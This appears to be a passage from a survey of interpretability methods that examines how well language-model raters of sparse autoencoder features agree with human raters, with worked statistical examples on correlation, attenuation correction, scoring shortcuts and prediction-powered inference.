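Some SAEs trained on this kind of sentence allowed edits about as effective as those made with the calculated directions. This supports the interpretations, but getting that evidence required a lot of prior knowledge from an earlier study of how GPT-2 Small solves this task. No such study exists for most of the features that people rate. Makelov and colleagues also warn that concepts which make sense to people may not be the ones a model uses.

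## Language models as raters

Human ratings are too expensive to collect for every feature. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have millions of features, and even with the savings that Oikarinen and colleagues achieved, human labels cost $2.16 per description. Most researchers therefore use a language model to rate them. Whether that is justified depends on how closely the model's scores match the scores people would give, and only a few studies have measured this.

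### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The first widely used method came from OpenAI. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Steven Bills and colleagues showed GPT-4 some passages that activate a neuron in GPT-2 and had it write a short description. GPT-4 then read the description and predicted the neuron's activation on every token of a set of passages. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations:

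$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Here $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$ and $\hat a_t$ is the prediction. If the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0, predictions of 0, 0, 3 and 0 score 1, because correlation doesn't depend on the overall scale. Predictions of 0, 3, 3 and 0 score 0.58, because the second token doesn't actually activate the feature.

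Simulation is slow because the model has to make a prediction for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced faster methods that need only yes-or-no answers from the model. In detection, the model is given a description and a passage and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are highlighted, and the model predicts whether the highlights fit the description.

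Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. Suppose a feature fires on the word "the" in mathematical prose, and its description is "the word 'the'". This description does well on fuzzing because it helps the model tell highlights on "the" from highlights on other words. It does badly on detection because nearly every English passage contains "the". The description "mathematical prose" would do well on detection and worse on fuzzing.

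Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each with Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model. Fuzzing would cost $676 and detection $588, both less than a cent per feature. The cheaper of two versions of simulation would cost about $3,600.

They also compared the scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions. People read about 700 passages and rated from 1 to 4 how well the description fitted each one. The human ratings had a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. Two other methods, which were cheaper or used a simpler kind of model, reached only 0.34 and 0.32.

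It is hard to tell from these figures whether 0.69 is good. The people and the model did different tasks, and if the human ratings were noisy, even a perfect method could not have matched them closely. A fairer comparison would give people and the model the same task and measure how well people agree with one another.

### The same task for people and models

Paulo and Belrose compared human and model raters on their intruder task, in which the rater finds the one text out of five that doesn't activate a feature. Across 56 features, the Spearman correlation between human accuracy and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, was 0.85. On a set of 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87. Claude's scores correlated with one person's at 0.86, nearly as high, and with the other's at 0.69.

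Random error in either set of scores lowers such correlations, as it may have done when Tian and colleagues compared sensitivity with automated interpretability. The correction used there comes from writing each observed score as a feature's underlying score plus an error, so that $X = T_X + e_X$ for the people and $Y = T_Y + e_Y$ for the model. If the errors are independent of each other and of the underlying scores, they increase the variances of $X$ and $Y$ but leave the covariance unchanged. The reliability $\rho_X$ is the variance of $T_X$ divided by the variance of $X$, so the standard deviation of $T_X$ is $\sqrt{\rho_X}$ times that of $X$. The same holds for $Y$, and therefore

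$$r_{XY} = r_{T_X T_Y}\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

The correction for attenuation divides the observed correlation by the square root of the human ratings' reliability. If two people are equally reliable and measure the same thing, the correlation between them estimates the reliability of either. If we take 0.87 as the reliability for people and treat Claude's scores as free of error, since it answered 50 questions per feature, the corrected correlation is $0.85/\sqrt{0.87}$, or 0.91.

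This is a rough estimate, because 0.85 and 0.87 come from different samples. People answered 10 to 20 questions per feature in the main comparison but three to five in the smaller one, so the reliability of their scores in the main comparison should be above 0.87. By the Spearman–Brown formula, going from four questions to 15 would raise the reliability to 0.96 and lower the corrected correlation to 0.87. In the smaller sample alone, Claude's average correlation with the two people was about 0.78, or 0.83 after correction.

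But 0.87 is also surprisingly high for so few questions. At 65% accuracy, a score based on four questions has a standard error of 0.24, which is probably about as large as the real differences between features. Scores from two people who answered separate questions should then correlate at only around 0.5. The two people may have answered the same questions, so that unusually easy or hard ones shifted both scores, or the 40 features may have been unusually varied. If they shared questions, 0.87 overstates how closely either person's scores would match scores from new questions, and the correction should be larger.

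The correlation also doesn't show whether people and models give similar scores on average. Paulo and Belrose report that people mostly found features more interpretable than Claude did. The smallest model they tested, Llama 3.1 8B, found the intruder only 27% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing, yet its scores correlated with people's at 0.64. Its scores could help rank features, but they would be useless for estimating how many features people understand.

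### High agreement and a modest correlation

In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a way of training SAEs that reduces feature absorption and the splitting of one concept across several features. They used GPT-5-mini to check that the features were still interpretable. One language model wrote a description of each feature from 15 examples, and GPT-5-mini used that description to predict which of 15 new texts would activate the feature. The feature's score is the share of correct predictions.

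Three annotators then did both steps for 30 features, writing their own descriptions and making 450 predictions each. On average, 97.3% of their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's. But their scores for the features had an average correlation of only 0.74 with the model's, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86.

Both figures can be right because the features had similar scores. Each question has only two answers, so when a person and the model disagree, exactly one of them is correct, and their scores for that feature move one text further apart or closer together. A match rate of 97.3% leaves about 12 disagreements among the 450 predictions. Suppose these fall on 12 different features, six in each direction. The difference between the two scores is then one text for 12 features and zero for the other 18, so its variance is 12/30, or 0.4. If both sets of scores have a variance of $V$, the correlation is

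$$r = 1 - \frac{0.4}{2V}$$

If the scores had a standard deviation of three texts, $V$ would be 9 and the correlation would be 0.98. With a standard deviation of 0.9 texts, the same 12 disagreements would lower the correlation to 0.75. The real scores were probably close together, since the averages for five kinds of SAE ranged from 0.88 to 0.92, or 13 to 14 correct answers out of 15.

Many of the predictions were also easy. In the study's example of a feature that responds to words for round shapes, nine of the 15 texts mention nothing round, so almost any rater would reject them. The low correlation makes the scores a weak basis for deciding which of two ordinary features is clearer, though, as with a low kappa in a sample of mostly clear features, it doesn't show that GPT-5-mini is a poor judge.

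The match rate doesn't guarantee accurate averages either. If all 12 disagreements went in the same direction, the average would change by 2.7 percentage points, but the new SAE and the one it was based on differed by only 0.3 points (0.924 and 0.921). Jin and colleagues claim only that their method doesn't significantly affect interpretability, which is the right way to read such a small difference.

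They also had GPT-5 repeat the scoring, and its correlations with GPT-5-mini ranged from 0.81 to 0.94, mostly higher than those between GPT-5-mini and people. The comparison is not fair, because the GPT-5 scoring covered more features and the two models may have worked from the same descriptions, while the annotators wrote their own. They compared each annotator with GPT-5-mini but not with the other annotators. Since all three annotators predicted activations for the same 30 features, comparing them with each other would show whether 0.74 is low or typical of agreement between people.

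### When two models are the only raters

Some studies use language models as raters with no human check. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) tested SAEs that need far less storage because most of the numbers in each feature's direction are fixed at zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o rated the coherence of 25 features from each of three SAEs on a scale of 1 to 5, without being told which SAE a feature came from. The average rating was 3.59 for an ordinary SAE, 3.72 for a moderately compressed one and 2.83 for an extremely compressed one.

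The two models' ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.74. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of the two would have a reliability of about 0.85. This means that a similar pair of models would probably give similar ratings, but it doesn't show that people would.

Each model also rated every feature three times, at a setting that makes its answers nearly repeatable, so the three ratings are closer to one rating repeated than to ratings from three people. Both models saw only the 15 strongest examples of each feature, so they could have agreed perfectly by giving the cats-and-invoices feature a 5. The drop at extreme compression is still fairly good evidence that something about the features changed, since the models couldn't see which SAE each feature came from. It isn't known how much worse people would find those features.

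### Testing an automated score with new human data

The evidence is stronger for image networks. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) automated the choice between two new images using DreamSim, a network trained to predict how similar two images look to people. Klindt and colleagues had tried to do this with a simpler measure of similarity. DreamSim compares each new image with the images that activate a unit most strongly and those that activate it least. A formula turns these similarities into a probability of choosing correctly, and the unit's score is the average probability over 20 questions.

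They first compared this score with the human responses from the study of nine image networks. Zimmermann and colleagues had tested simpler predictors in that study, such as how rarely a unit is active, and found none with a meaningful relationship to how well people understood the unit. The DreamSim score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy on single units. Because each human score came from about 30 answers, they estimated that even a perfect predictor would reach only 0.82. The correction for attenuation follows the same reasoning as this noise ceiling, and dividing 0.80 by 0.82 gives a corrected correlation of about 0.98.

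Among the units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that nobody had tested, they then selected the 42 with the highest automated scores and the 42 with the lowest in each network. Before collecting any new ratings, they used the scores to predict an average accuracy of 99% for the high-scoring units and about 60% for the low-scoring ones. In a new experiment with 236 participants, accuracy came close to these predictions, and accuracy on randomly chosen units fell in between.

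This is a much better test than a correlation in existing data, because the score could have picked out units that were easy for DreamSim but not for people. The correlation in the new data was 0.85, but this is probably inflated because the sample contained only extreme units, the easiest to rank.

The score still has the same weaknesses as the human task. It provides little information about the middle of a unit's activation range, and because the task also uses the images that activate the unit least, raters can solve it by elimination. A close match between the automated rater and people therefore doesn't show that either has understood the unit.

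The automated score allows much larger studies. Zimmermann and colleagues applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 networks and estimated that the same study with people would have cost over a billion dollars. Networks that classified images better tended to have less interpretable units. Colin and colleagues found the same trend in six networks, but it was not statistically significant.

The authors hope that others will use such scores to train more interpretable networks. That would require new human checks, because training could produce units that are easy for DreamSim but not for people, and the existing validation data contain no units trained this way.

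### Do models share mistakes?

Language models are trained on much of the same text, so their ratings may agree for reasons unrelated to the feature. For example, they might all rate features with an obvious topic higher than features that follow a grammatical rule. In Paulo and Belrose's study, the four larger models' ratings correlated at 0.85 to 0.91 with one another but only 0.77 to 0.84 with people's ratings.

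Noise in the human scores could explain some of this gap. Suppose the models and people have nothing in common except the underlying score that people measure. If the human scores have a reliability of $\rho$, two models with human correlations of $r_1$ and $r_2$ should then have a correlation with each other of

$$\frac{r_1 r_2}{\rho}$$

Claude's ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with people's ratings, and those of QwQ 32B, another language model, had a correlation of 0.78. The correlation between the two models was 0.91. If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.87, the expected correlation between the models is only about 0.75, which would mean they share something that is missing from the human ratings. If the reliability is only 0.72, though, the expected correlation is 0.91, the same as the observed one. Since 0.87 may well be too high, these data don't settle whether the models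 share something that the human ratings lack.

If models do share something extra, it may be an ability to see real patterns that people miss rather than a mistake. Paulo and Belrose argue against this because people usually scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that the model was not using patterns too complicated for people. That is reasonable evidence about most of their features, but an average could hide a few on which Claude scored higher. Current models are also much more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and more likely to find patterns that people can't.

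The base64 feature A/1/1544 would be a good test. A model that can decode base64 might predict the feature's activations well, while most people would have to guess. The model's high score would correctly show that the feature has a pattern, but would be wrong as an estimate of how many people could recognise it unaided.

Models can also do rating tasks that would be tedious for people. Paulo and Belrose asked Llama 3.1 70B to find the intruder among five texts that all activated the same feature, where the intruder did so at a different strength from the other four. When the four texts came from the strongest tenth of activations and the intruder from the weakest, Llama found it 51% of the time, so many features seem to change visibly as their activation falls. When the intruder was the strong text and the other four were weak, accuracy was only about 13%, which is below chance. Llama must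 have systematically chosen the wrong texts, and without human answers to the same questions, it isn't clear whether people would make the same mistake.

Results with 2026 models are still sparse. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* used two AI raters, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, and four human raters. Both models gave their highest average score to the same image-generation method as the people did. With only three methods, two models choosing at random would both match the people's favourite one time in nine. The result is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence that the models and people agreed on particular features.

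### High scores without reading the description

A model can also score well because the questions are easy to answer without knowing anything about the feature. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found such shortcuts in fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The tests covered 500 features of GPT-2 small. In 91% of the activating passages, the strongest activation was on the middle token, because the software had centered each passage on that activation. In the non-activating passages, highlights rarely fell on the middle token.

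A rule that classifies a passage as activating whenever its middle token is highlighted had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on activating and non-activating passages) of 0.979. The language models that had read the descriptions averaged 0.838. The exact figure of 0.979 is uncertain because the website hadn't stored the highlights, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the software's code. If the highlights in non-activating passages had been placed at random, the rule would have scored 0.880. A second rule, which only counts highlights and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 0.969.

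The language models may not have used the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few passages where it gave the wrong answer (16 per model). But a high score on these tests is poor evidence that a description is accurate, because a rule that ignores the description can score even higher. Heap and colleagues' high scores for features of random networks are a similar reason for caution, though those descriptions may have been accurate.

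Chen recommends reporting each score beside that of the best rule that doesn't use the description, and repeating the test with descriptions shuffled among features. Shuffling takes little effort, and the results are easy to interpret. On passages cut at random positions, one model's simulation score averaged 0.331 with the correct descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the model must have been using the descriptions. The same control would be worthwhile with human raters, who could also notice that the important word is always in the middle of the passage.

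### Using people to correct a model

Researchers don't have to choose between a few human ratings and many automated ones. In prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model rates a large set of items and people rate a small random sample of them. The sample shows how far the model's average is from the human average, and researchers correct the full set by that amount. If the model scores $N$ features and people also score $n$ of them, the estimate of the average human score is

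$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - m_j)$$

where $m$ is the model's score and $h$ is the human score. Suppose a model's average accuracy on an intruder task is 55% across 10,000 features. On a random sample of 100 of them, the model averages 54% and people average 66%. The correction is 12 points, so the estimated human average for the whole SAE is 67%.

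When $N$ is much larger than $n$, the variance of this estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\text{variance of } h}{N}\;+\;\frac{\text{variance of } (h-m)}{n}$$

if the model's scores vary about as much as people's. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.84. The variance of the difference is 2 × 0.0625 × 0.16, or 0.02, and the standard error of the estimate is 0.014. The 100 human scores alone would have a standard error of 0.025, so adding the model is worth about as much as having people rate another 200 features.

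The gain depends heavily on the correlation between the model's scores and the human scores. At 0.5, the difference between the two varies as much as the human scores do, so the model's scores don't improve the estimate. Below 0.5, they make it worse. A later version of the method avoids this by giving the model's scores less weight when they predict human scores badly.

To compare two SAEs, researchers need human ratings for a sample of features from each. If a model underrates grammatical features, a correction measured on one SAE would be too small for another that has more of them. The method also corrects only averages. It can't identify which of the other 9,900 features the model rated wrongly, so it is little help in picking out individual features.

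In 2025, Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed the alternative annotator test, which assesses whether a model could take the place of one of the raters. It needs at least three people who have rated the same items. For each person, researchers check on each item whether that person's rating or the model's is closer to the remaining raters' ratings, and count ties in favour of both.

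Suppose three people and a model rate 100 features. The model's ratings are closer than the first person's to those of the other two people on 40 features, the first person's are closer on 35, and they tie on 25. The model does at least as well as the person on 65% of the features, and the person does at least as well as the model on 60%. Because a model is much cheaper, the test allows it to score slightly lower than the person, by a margin that researchers set in advance. If the margin is 15 points, the model's 5-point lead puts it 20 points above the lowest score allowed. The standard error is about 9 points, so a gap this large is unlikely to be luck, and the model counts as beating the first person. To pass the test, the model has to beat at least half of the people in this way, after a correction for making several comparisons.

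The test measures how well a model agrees with the human raters, not whether its ratings are correct. For example, a model that recognises encoded text in A/1/1544 could score lower than people who all see "no pattern". For performance tasks, researchers can avoid this problem by scoring the model and each person against the feature's real activations instead of against the other raters.
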